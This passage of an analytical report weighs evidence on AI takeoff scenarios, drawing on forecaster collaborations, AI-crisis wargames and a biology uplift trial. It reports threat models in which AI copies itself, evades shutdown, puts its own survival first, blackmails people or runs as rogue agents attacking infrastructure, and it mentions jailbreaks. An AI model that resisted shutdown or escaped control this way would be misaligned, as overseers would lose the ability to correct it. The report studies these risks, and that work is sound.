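| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | Sceptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% | 1.2% |
| METR or a similar body finds AI can copy itself and evade shutdown | Sceptics | 1% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
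| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to wipe out humanity will exist by 2100 | Sceptics | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% | 0.45% |

Both groups would learn most from finding that people like themselves had changed their minds. This may partly be deference, but it may also be sensible, since a trusted colleague who changes position has probably seen new evidence. Apart from that, the concerned group cared most about alignment, while the sceptics wanted evidence of lethal technology and of AI systems that actually seek power.

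The METR question narrowed the disagreement the most. The organisers asked it in a short and a long form, and one or the other was the best question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of opponents. No other question was best for more than seven. Most of the narrowing would come from a "no". If there is no such finding by 2030, the concerned group will worry a little less, because years of progress will have passed without these abilities appearing. A "yes" would raise the median sceptic's estimate of the risk tenfold, but only to 1%.

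Even this question has problems. Several concerned participants said a "yes" would reassure them, since it would mean that testers were catching dangerous abilities in time. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the forum LessWrong asked what counts as avoiding deactivation. Keeping copies on space rented from several cloud companies might be enough, or the AI might have to break into secure private data centres, which is far harder. The two camps could therefore still disagree in 2030 about whether the event had happened.

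Six questions had no value for the median member of either group. One was whether US growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. Many participants thought growth had little to do with the risk, and some noted that the US had grown that fast in the late 1990s. Near-term growth forecasts from surveys of economists therefore have little bearing on this part of the dispute.

Faster growth matters more, but participants disagreed about what it would mean for risk. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2%. Every sceptic's estimate was lower than every concerned participant's. Across both groups, ten people thought such growth would be a sign of higher risk, eight thought it would be a sign of lower risk and four saw no connection. The eight reasoned that people would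 have to be controlling powerful AI fairly well to get so much useful work out of it. Public arguments are usually about whether the growth will happen, as in *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate in the magazine Asterisk about AI and explosive growth. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest putting more of that effort into what growth would imply for risk.

### What the two sides agreed on

A participant suggested asking about a wider range of outcomes over a longer period, and the two groups' answers to that question were much closer. "Bad outcome" in the table means that AI causes extinction, halves the population or leaves people rating their lives below 4 out of 10 on average.

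| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, AI beats people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work | 88% | 90% |
| By 2100, such AI exists but isn't widely used | 4% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| Bad outcome before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Bad outcome in 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Bad outcome in 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |
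| No bad outcome by 3023 | 60% | 70% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

(The sceptics' figures for bad outcomes and for none add up to about 110% because each is a separate median.)

The concerned group's final median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics', but its median for any bad outcome by 2100 was less than five times theirs. So a large part of the dispute is about whether anyone would survive and whether civilisation would recover, and much of the rest is about timing. The median sceptic expects very capable AI this century and thinks it may well go badly, but centuries from now.

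The sceptics' reasons for the delay resemble the economists' objections to explosive growth. Some expected a "long tail" of important jobs that AI still couldn't do, much as Charles Jones expects weak links. Others thought robots would lag far behind software, or that people would decide not to use powerful AI or find it too expensive. The concerned group replied that an AI wouldn't need robots, because it could act through computers and through people it paid or blackmailed. Engineers could help with the question about robots and economists with the one about remaining jobs, but neither could say much about the other large disagreement, which was whether advanced AI would develop goals that give it a reason to kill people. The sceptics thought such goals were a small part of a huge range of possible goals. The concerned group thought that AI systems with many different goals would want resources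 and resist being switched off, and that this alone could give them a reason to kill people.

### *AI 2027* and "normal technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* in the same month as *AI 2027*. They argue that AI will spread through the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In July 2025, Kapoor and Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team joined a two-day workshop with the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini and tried to find near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed. To their surprise, they failed. Carlini then drafted a joint statement, and Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the *AI 2027* authors revised it until they were all satisfied. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, from November 2025, lists eleven points:

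1. Until "strong AGI" arrives, AI will be a normal technology. (Strong AGI can do virtually everything the best people can, but faster and more cheaply.)
2. Strong AGI built and put to use in the near future would not be normal.
3. AI will soon match human experts on most existing benchmarks.
4. AI may still fail at everyday tasks at the end of 2029, such as booking a flight, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade.
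5. AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet.
6. Nobody has solved alignment.
7. AI must not make important decisions or control critical systems.
8. Transparency, audits and reporting are beneficial.
9. Governments need the expertise to follow what AI companies are doing.
10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
11. A secret intelligence explosion would be bad, and governments should watch for one.

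The second point is the most useful for judging takeoff scenarios. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if strong AGI were in use within a decade, their own framework would have failed or stopped being useful. They therefore disagree with *AI 2027* mainly about its capability premise. They think nobody can build strong AGI just by scaling up models in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from the real world, which would limit the pace. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The *AI 2027* team's median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035. This partly fits Cunningham's claim that the disagreement is about the AI and not the economics, but someone could agree that the world would stop being normal without agreeing that the robot economy would double every year.

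Some of the other points of agreement are vague. On benchmarks, the authors agreed only that it was "possible" for AI to beat the best humans on a long list of tests by 2027 or 2028, and they admitted that "big deal" was hard to define. They published no probabilities showing how far anyone's views had moved. Shared predictions can also be wrong. Both teams expected AI to still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but by late 2026 AI systems were proving famous open conjectures in mathematics.

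The workshop's failure is bad news for anyone hoping for an early test between the two views. If both sides give the same odds for events in the next few years, by the arithmetic above none of those events can be expected to bring them closer. The authors say in Asterisk that they are working on measures that would show early which of the two futures is coming. These measures will be useful only if the two teams predict different values for them.

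### Pairing forecasters with specialists

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, held a two-day workshop in 2023 with the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. About 20 people worked in teams, each with AI engineers, policy specialists and at least one professional forecaster. They started from four scenarios for 2030, including one in which society chooses to halt AI at about the level of GPT-5 and one in which humanity is extinct. The teams listed developments that might lead to each scenario and then made conditional forecasts about them.

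Conditional questions linked the steps of a scenario, so that policy specialists could judge how governments would react without first settling how dangerous AI would be. The estimated chance of American limits on computing power by 2025 was 30% if a moderate AI catastrophe came first and 10% if it didn't. The estimated chance that AI agents would improve the software around them, and so improve themselves, was 90% without restrictions on how models can call themselves and 67% with them.

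The workshop wasn't designed to pair people who disagreed, and it can't show whether anyone persuaded anyone else. Only five or six people answered the typical question, and Metaculus published the overall median without separating forecasters from specialists. Some definitions were also broad. Participants put the chance of a "moderate AI catastrophe" by 2030 at 80%, but a disaster counted if it led one senior official of a major power to express concern in public. They put the chance of a catastrophe that killed over a tenth of humanity at 2%.

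### Is it enough to find the disagreement?

The 2023 participants were unlikely to persuade each other in eight weeks. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance that their estimate will ever rise above 1%, so the sceptics were bound to find most questions uninformative. Events before 2030 also couldn't settle what would happen in the seventy years after. And the organisers had picked people because they disagreed strongly, which probably made them harder to persuade than a random group of experts.

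The two groups also started from different comparisons. Many sceptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began with the large animals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group was more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, whereas sceptics wanted to see a dangerous system first. Seven of the nine sceptics who considered the question would not change their forecasts even if the leading alignment researchers became half as worried. Because they gave the theorists so little weight, more discussion of alignment theory was unlikely to help.

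Adversarial collaborations on other subjects don't convert many participants either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who looked back on their collaborations said that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when each side's theory holds, which they counted as progress. These scholars could run a study together and look at the result, but forecasters can't observe the year 2100 in advance, so a forecasting project has to find a question that resolves sooner and whose answer both sides accept as evidence.

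By that standard, the 2023 project was a partial success. It produced one question that many of the pairs accepted and showed that several popular ones, including near-term growth, were not worth arguing about. But its best question accounts for only about 5% of the typical gap. The rest of the diagnosis, including the different starting points, comes mostly from participants' written reasons, and no one has tested whether changing those views would change the forecasts.

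Whether the remaining gap matters depends on the decision. An insurer would need to know whether the risk was 1% or 30%. One sceptic argued that governments don't need to know this, because a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying is already high enough to call for the same response as a 25% chance. Those numbers are close to the two camps' median estimates for such a disaster, 1% and 32%.

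## Wargames and tabletop exercises

Tabletop exercises suit the political steps of a takeoff scenario, such as the committee vote that splits *AI 2027* into two endings, because those steps depend on what people choose when they are short of time and don't trust each other. Someone playing the president has to decide before the round ends, while forecasters in an adversarial collaboration can spend weeks working out what a government would probably do. The AI Futures Project used such exercises while writing *AI 2027*.

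### How a game runs

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes an afternoon playing one of the project's later games with about a dozen people. One played the US president, another played the chief of staff, and a third represented everyone who works on AI safety. Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, played the AI. A facilitator from the project guided the game through 30-minute rounds, each covering a few months.

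The organisers had already decided that AI progress would follow the timetable in *AI 2027*. Adler, who played the AI, rolled dice to determine its goals. The result was an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. The players then pursued their characters' goals, drawing on their experience in areas such as AI and national security, while the AI became more capable every round.

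Adler admits that no person can plan as well as a superintelligence. A facilitator can make up for this by ruling that the AI's plans succeed, but then the facilitator is deciding how powerful a superintelligence is.

*Intelligence Rising*, a game that grew out of work at Oxford and Cambridge in 2017, has more detailed rules for judging what happens. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, describe them. Two teams usually play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn covers two years:

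1. Every team picks up to two policies and divides its research effort among projects, without knowing what the others have picked.
2. The facilitator works out the results from the teams' budgets and their scores for soft power, military power and cyber power, often with a roll of the dice.
3. Research moves the teams along a fixed path of four levels, which ends in AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did.
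4. If a team deploys that final AI, another roll decides whether it is safe.

Teams can try any policy they think of, so the facilitator often has to decide on the spot whether, say, the US government could nationalise a technology company. A game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), and its designers have struggled to shorten it.

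RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises take two hours. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person. In most of the published exercises, ten to sixteen players act as the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. They hear a briefing on a crisis, discuss what to recommend, and then hear a second briefing on how the crisis has developed. The organisers write both briefings beforehand, so the players' recommendations don't affect the second one. Nobody rolls dice or rules on whether a policy would have worked. Rich Girven of the project team reports that RAND had run nine such scenarios a total of 52 times by late 2025.

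### Nobody waits

Gruetzemacher and two other facilitators ran 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* between September 2020 and July 2024. In almost all of them, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay for safety, but no team took it. Many of these players knew the arguments about AI risk, and those playing companies had often spent earlier turns telling governments how important safety was.

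No rule forced that choice on the players, which makes it the most interesting result of the series. It supports the assumption in the race ending of *AI 2027* that people who have been warned may carry on anyway. But the game also discouraged waiting. Each team had conditions for winning, the afternoon was nearly over, and, unlike a real company, the players would not have to live with the consequences of gambling with humanity's future.

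Teams often reached the most advanced AI on the same final turn. Each then rolled separately for safety, and the story ended badly if any of the systems was unsafe. If three teams each had an 80% chance of a safe system, all three would be safe about 51% of the time. *AI 2027* focuses on one leading American company and one Chinese rival, so it has fewer chances for this kind of failure.

The players also disrupted the supply of chips, which *AI 2027* assumes will grow at its normal rate. In about a third of the most recent games, the Chinese team seized Taiwan's chip factories, mainly because of competition over computing power. Such disruptions slowed AI development but didn't stop it, and made the two sides trust each other less. In quite a few games, the side losing the race attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

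Teams rarely agreed to slow down. When they did, the facilitators secretly asked each one whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated. This is a reason to worry about the chip agreement in *Plan A*, but it doesn't show that the agreement would fail. The facilitators made cheating harder when teams had put more effort into checking compliance, and *Plan A* puts a lot of effort into such checks.

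Some of the other findings come partly from the game's rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that full nationalisation of AI companies is acceptable in China but not in the West, but they made American teams that tried it pass extra checks, which represented opposition in Congress or a lawsuit. They also report that governments reacted too slowly, in a game they had designed so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The governments could still have acted early, but mostly didn't. Some were working on misinformation and data rules while companies were automating jobs on a large scale.

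The findings about China need even more caution. Players on the Chinese team usually took safety at least as seriously as those on the American team, and the facilitators say that over the years they became more accepting of China "winning" the race. But most of the games were held in Britain or elsewhere in Europe, and most players came from Europe or the US, so their choices are evidence of how they imagine Beijing would act. The facilitators noticed that even Americans found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

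### Is it a crisis, and who is in charge?

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise with 50 players in total. The players first heard that a huge cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted much of the country, and that nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the story, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading through the world's computer systems. The players had no leaked memo like the one in *AI 2027*, which alerts the public and the government to the danger of Agent-4.

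All four groups argued about who was responsible, because the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. If China had attacked, the groups thought the US should prepare for a wider conflict, perhaps over Taiwan. If it was terrorists, the groups wanted an international coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to stop it from spreading. If the US wrongly blamed China, it could spend the first week preparing to fight China when it needed China's help.

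They also doubted that the government could carry out its own decisions. Every group wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines, but nobody had a list of which robots and automated systems were in use or which were at risk. The companies that made and ran them would have to cooperate, and some were foreign. Two groups discussed what to ask of the public and couldn't agree on whether civilians should destroy suspect machines, since some might be needed for the recovery.

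*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises in which senior policymakers from Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals used FlowGPT, an AI model that the government had publicly backed and funded, to carry out a wave of cyberattacks. The players had no agreed criteria for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also had no reliable way to assess the model themselves and depended on what its developer chose to tell them. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong product.

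In the second half, a rival released an equally capable model with few safeguards that anyone could download. Any influence the ministers had over FlowGPT's developer was no use against the rival's model.

These exercises are evidence against scenarios in which a government quickly understands what AI is doing and gives orders that people can carry out. They can't show how long a real government would take, because the players had two hours and could not call government departments. A real cabinet would have more information but also more people to consult.

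*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) tested how fear of China affects American decisions. The race ending also depends on an assumption about this effect. In six runs, players heard that China was starting a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months. An American company then told them that it had already reached AGI and wanted government support. The players had to decide whether to believe either claim.

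The players disagreed about what to do next. Those most worried about falling behind wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's, while those most worried about safety would have given up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing. People who thought the first country to reach AGI would keep its advantage favoured more aggressive action, even if that meant bypassing normal government procedures. Fear of China pushed some players towards a race, as in *AI 2027*, but others drew the opposite conclusion from the same briefing. RAND's summary doesn't give the number on each side, so it doesn't help in judging whether a 6–4 vote is realistic.

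### Would rivals cooperate?

Once all four Robot Insurgency groups knew that a rogue AI was to blame, they said cooperation with China was vital. They wanted a private channel to Beijing set up before a crisis began. Players of *Intelligence Rising* found such cooperation much harder to achieve.

The difference may come from which countries the players represented. *Intelligence Rising* has a Chinese team, which can refuse an offer or cheat. All the roles in Robot Insurgency were American, so no player could refuse a US offer. RAND's result shows that people playing US officials would want China's help, but not that they would get it. Adding a second room, in which China specialists answered the American proposals, would test *Plan A* better.

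The European players couldn't decide how widely to share information about the attacks. The options ranged from telling only a small group of trusted allies to including potential adversaries. The players found international negotiations too slow for the crisis and wanted arrangements that could start quickly.

In March 2025, the Canadian government and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota report that about 30 people considered five possible situations in 2030, from stalled AI progress to a superintelligence that nobody can control. Three of the five involved superintelligence, and the proposed response to all three was international cooperation. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that countries like Canada, which don't host the leading AI companies, prepare agreements that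 the US and China could join later.

The organisers chose scenarios that would illustrate neglected risks, and the workshop did not test how likely those scenarios were. Most of them were alarming, but this is little evidence that such outcomes are likely.

### Who played

RAND has also run exercises closer to the specialist fields that takeoff scenarios depend on. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises about a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. The 119 players included subject-matter experts, officials and analysts. They debated whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or changes them completely. In May 2026, RAND and the event's host, Sunnylands (2026), held a "cyber surprise" exercise with security officials from six federal agencies, congressional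 staff, researchers and leaders of AI labs.

The clearest example of a game with players from outside AI is the *AGI × Animals Wargame*, which adapted the AI Futures Project's exercise for 19 leaders of the animal-welfare movement in Warsaw in September 2025. The organisers assigned roles to match the players' expertise in areas such as farming companies, alternative proteins and the media. Moves by the great powers and shocks to the food supply repeatedly overrode the players' plans, and mass campaigning did badly once governments began to fear unrest. Many campaigners may not have considered how much their usual methods depend on political stability. However, the organisers wrote the starting scenario themselves and call it an amateur forecast.

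| Exercise | Players | From outside AI and national security |
|---|---|---|
| *Intelligence Rising*, 43 games | Usually 8–12 a game, more at conferences | No count; insurance companies arranged two games |
| AI Futures Project, Adler's game | About 12 | Not stated |
| Robot Insurgency, 4 runs | 50 (17 current or former officials, 33 analysts) | No count; those invited included Treasury and Commerce officials |
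| Two Moonshots, 6 runs | Not in RAND's summary | Not in RAND's summary |
| Viral Uplift, 10 runs | 119 | Some subject-matter experts; no number in RAND's summary |
| Cyber surprise, May 2026 | Not stated | None mentioned |
| European exercises, 3 runs | 15–20 senior officials each | Not in RAND's summary |
| Canadian workshop | About 30 | No count; mainly security officials, AI researchers and industry |
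| *AGI × Animals Wargame* | 19 | All were leaders in the animal movement |

At least 39 of the 43 *Intelligence Rising* games included people who worked on AI or were training to. All five conference games took place at meetings of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be unusually concerned about AI risk. Manufacturing engineers and growth economists, who could judge the robot factories and growth rates, don't appear in any of these descriptions.

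Playing a role doesn't give someone the knowledge of a person who does the job. Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (2026) describes another RAND exercise in which players "took on roles" as business and civil society leaders. We can't tell from that description whether any of them had ever run a business. Organizers can recruit people from business and civil society instead. About a third of the participants in Partnership on AI's *Planning for more than one future*, a scenario workshop about work in 2030, came from industry, and most of the others came from unions or civil society groups.

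### What the organisers decide

A game can test an assumption only if the players can change it. If the organisers assume that the number of robots doubles every year, it will do so in every game, and running more games will add no evidence about whether that growth rate is realistic.

The speed of AI progress is usually one of these fixed assumptions. In *Intelligence Rising*, AI advances faster than its designers thought most likely, because they wanted players to feel what rapid progress might be like. To their surprise, the faster pace proved more accurate than their estimates. The designers chose this pace, so the players did not contribute to its accuracy.

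RAND sets its exercises 12 to 18 months ahead and asks players to assume that technology and world politics are otherwise much as they are today. In Robot Insurgency, the AI agents had already spread around the world by the second briefing. Players could say that current defences would fail against such agents, but they could not show whether such agents were possible. The same is true of the virus in Viral Uplift.

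### Dark Winter

Dark Winter, an American exercise held at Andrews Air Force Base in June 2001, shows how much can depend on one fixed number. Former senior officials and others played a National Security Council facing a smallpox attack, with former senator Sam Nunn as the president and Oklahoma governor Frank Keating as himself. The attack infected about 3,000 people in three states, and the country had only 12 million doses of vaccine. By the end of the exercise, thirteen days into the scenario, there were 16,000 cases in 25 states. The players saw a worst-case projection of 3 million cases and 1 million deaths within a few more weeks.

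The organisers based that projection on the assumption that every patient would infect ten others. At that rate, three rounds of infection turn 3,000 cases into 3 million.

Epidemiologists disputed Dark Winter's assumption that each patient would infect ten others. Later in 2001, Martin Meltzer and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention concluded that patients in past outbreaks had infected fewer than two others on average, and they used three in their own model. Raymond Gani and Steve Leach, writing in *Nature* the same year, estimated between 3.5 and 6 for a population with little immunity. The table applies each figure to Dark Winter's 3,000 initial cases, assuming nobody tries to stop the disease.

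| People infected by each patient | Where the figure comes from | New cases after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Dark Winter | 3,000,000 |
| 6 | Gani and Leach, high end | 648,000 |
| 3.5 | Gani and Leach, low end | About 129,000 |
| 3 | Meltzer and colleagues' model | 81,000 |
| 2 | Just above Meltzer and colleagues' historical average | 24,000 |

In *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (2002), Tara O'Toole, Michael Mair and Thomas Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University, which had helped to organise the exercise, defended their figure for how fast smallpox would spread. They pointed to European outbreaks in which it had spread at least that fast before doctors recognised it. Few Americans still had much immunity, since routine vaccination had ended in 1972, and most doctors had never seen a case. They thought a lower figure would be unreasonably optimistic.

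Both sides were partly right. Gani and Leach found that infections in hospitals had roughly doubled the early spread in Europe, and doubling their range gives 7 to 12. Ten is therefore defensible for the first round of infections, before anyone knows what the disease is. It is much harder to defend for three rounds in a row, because by then hospitals would be isolating patients and people would be avoiding each other.

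Some of Dark Winter's lessons don't depend on the assumed transmission rate. Federal and state leaders disagreed about who had authority over what, as they might have done in an epidemic a tenth the size. The lesson about vaccine shortages also holds at a lower rate, at least in part, because Meltzer and colleagues still recommended a stockpile of about 40 million doses. But the death toll of a million Americans followed from the organisers' assumption, so the exercise isn't evidence that smallpox would kill that many.

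Takeoff games use similar numbers, such as how quickly AI research speeds up or factories convert. Organisers could ask the relevant specialists for a range before the game, then run the game once at each end of that range. If players made the same decision both times, that decision would be worth taking seriously even if nobody knew the true rate.

### Few runs and no comparison groups

With only four runs of a game, a coincidence could easily look like a rule. If half of all possible groups would respond to a crisis in a certain way, four groups in a row would do so one time in sixteen. Smith and colleagues also made small changes to Robot Insurgency between runs to sharpen the discussion, so the four runs weren't identical.

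A single run can also miss an important problem of the kind that games are good at exposing. Only one of the four groups pointed out that a rogue AI might have compromised the telephone and internet networks that the government would need to coordinate its response.

The 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* provide a larger sample, but they weren't independent. The same three people ran them, often for groups who knew each other's circles, and regularly compared notes. If about forty teams had independently chosen whether to wait and none did, the true share of teams that would wait would probably be below about 7%, but the links between the games make that estimate less reliable.

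Those three had also helped to design the game, and they co-wrote the paper about it. They acknowledge that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, and much of the paper therefore relies on what they remembered, in some cases almost four years later. A colleague who hadn't run any of the games led the discussion in which they pooled their conclusions. That may have reduced any bias, but it couldn't make up for the missing records. RAND had a notetaker in every session, but its own analysts still decided afterwards which issues had mattered most.

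None of these organisers reports a comparison group. They could have given similar people the same briefing and asked them to discuss it for two hours without playing roles. If those people had raised the same worries about China and shutting down machines, the role-playing would have added little. Asking players for private forecasts before and after a game would also show whether they had changed their minds, and in which direction.

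Most of these games had a purpose other than testing takeoff scenarios. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed theirs mainly for teaching, and Girven describes RAND's goal as "not prediction but preparedness". A minister who learns during a game that nobody has a list of critical systems can order one the next day, even if the scenario was unlikely.

RAND's plans for Robot Insurgency would make it more like an experiment. In future runs, some players may be able to identify the attacker quickly, or start with better-protected infrastructure. If the players who could identify the attacker agreed on a response instead of arguing about China, that would be fair evidence that uncertainty about the attacker had paralyzed earlier groups. A cybersecurity specialist would still need to judge whether anyone could identify a real attacker that fast.

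## Biology: expert forecasts checked against laboratory trials

Takeoff scenarios make two main claims about biology. The first is that AI will soon help unskilled people cause deadly outbreaks. In *AI 2027*, a cheap public model can provide this help by July 2027. The second is that AI will produce decades' worth of medical progress in a few years. Researchers have tested part of the outbreak claim in a laboratory, and specialists predicted the result beforehand. The medical claim is harder to test, but drug developers know how long their work takes, so we can calculate how much time faster thinking could save.

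### A virology test that AI passed early

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%.

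The participants then considered 13 capabilities that AI might gain. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% a year if AI could do that, and the superforecasters' answers were similar. Over ten years, a risk of 0.3% a year adds up to about 3%, and 1.5% a year to about 14%.

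Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, a few months after the survey.

The experts thought safeguards could remove most of the extra risk. Their median forecast of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a dangerous virus. It fell to 0.4% if, in the same scenario, AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks (tricks for getting round safety rules) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

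*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* starts from practical skill, because a model can score well on a written test without being much use to a beginner in a laboratory. It estimates a 0.15% yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. If AI raised the share of science graduates who could make a complex virus by ten percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack, the chance might rise to 1%, which would mean about 12,000 more expected deaths a year. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the estimate gave similar medians, though all were very uncertain. The main input is how many more people succeed with AI than without it, which a laboratory trial can measure.

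### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that came close to measuring this. The non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human help on a set of tasks resembling those needed to make a virus. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety filters were off.

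Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to be statistically significant. This result came from the trial itself, whereas Dark Winter's organisers had decided in advance how fast smallpox would spread.

However, so few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a fairly large effect. A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if that effect is real. Hong and colleagues had aimed for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of people would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. At the success rate they saw, the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success from 6.6% to about 12%, and 73% power to detect a tripling, which would have raised it to about 17%.

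The trial makes very large effects unlikely. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the groups' success rates is 0.24 to 2.62. At the upper end, AI would raise success from 6.6% to about 17%, so the ten-point rise in the lone-attacker estimate is only just compatible with the result.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (80% versus 63%). The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success in a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

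Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because nobody can reach the fifth step of a task without completing the first four. The combined estimate is also weaker evidence than the main result, because they added that analysis after the trial, when they knew how few people had succeeded.

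### Who predicted the result

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions that 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists made before the trial's results were known. The table shows the median predictions for the share of people who would complete all three core tasks, and the figures Hong and colleagues had used to plan the trial.

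| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, though there were so few virologists that the difference may be due to chance. Their biggest mistake was expecting 30% of beginners to succeed without AI, more than four times the true figure. After years of doing this work, they may have forgotten how hard it is at first. They expected AI to add about ten percentage points, close to the superforecasters' estimate of eight.

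Specialists in the two surveys made errors in opposite directions. They expected AI to take much longer than it did to match top virologists on a test, but they also expected it to help beginners more than it did. A scenario writer who corrected only the capability forecast, or only the impact forecast, could end up further from the truth than before.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the result and again estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

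The starting figure of 0.3% is surprising, because the earlier panel's median expert had put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists, and it had done so by the time of this survey. The two panels had different members, and AI companies had strengthened some safeguards in between. But the gap may also come from how people answer conditional questions. When the test result was hypothetical, the experts may have imagined an AI that was dangerous in many other ways too. Once a real model had passed and there was no sign of an epidemic, the test may have seemed less important. Similar doubts apply to any forecast conditional on a benchmark score.

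Parry and colleagues also asked what would make the forecasters more worried. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the forecasters' median estimate of the risk would be 0.7%. They didn't expect this soon, predicting that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a repeat in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These predictions could easily be too low, given how far off the earlier panel was about the virology test.

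### Clumsy hands or bad advice

One explanation for the trial's result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, know-how that people acquire only by practice. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a technique is easier to copy from a video than from a written description. If lack of tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, better chatbots may not help beginners much.

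In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found evidence for another explanation in the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. One core task began with choices that people could make entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them finished the task, so nearly four fifths seemed to have failed at the practical work. But the notebooks showed that only 29 people had used a combination in their final attempt that could have worked. The success rate in the practical part could therefore be as high as 12 in 29, or 41%, compared with 21% on the original count.

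The models in the trial had often given bad advice. By 2026, newer models avoided several of these mistakes and handled badly written questions better. A repeat of the trial might therefore find a larger effect, though perhaps not a much larger one, since even people who had made the right choices failed more often than they succeeded.

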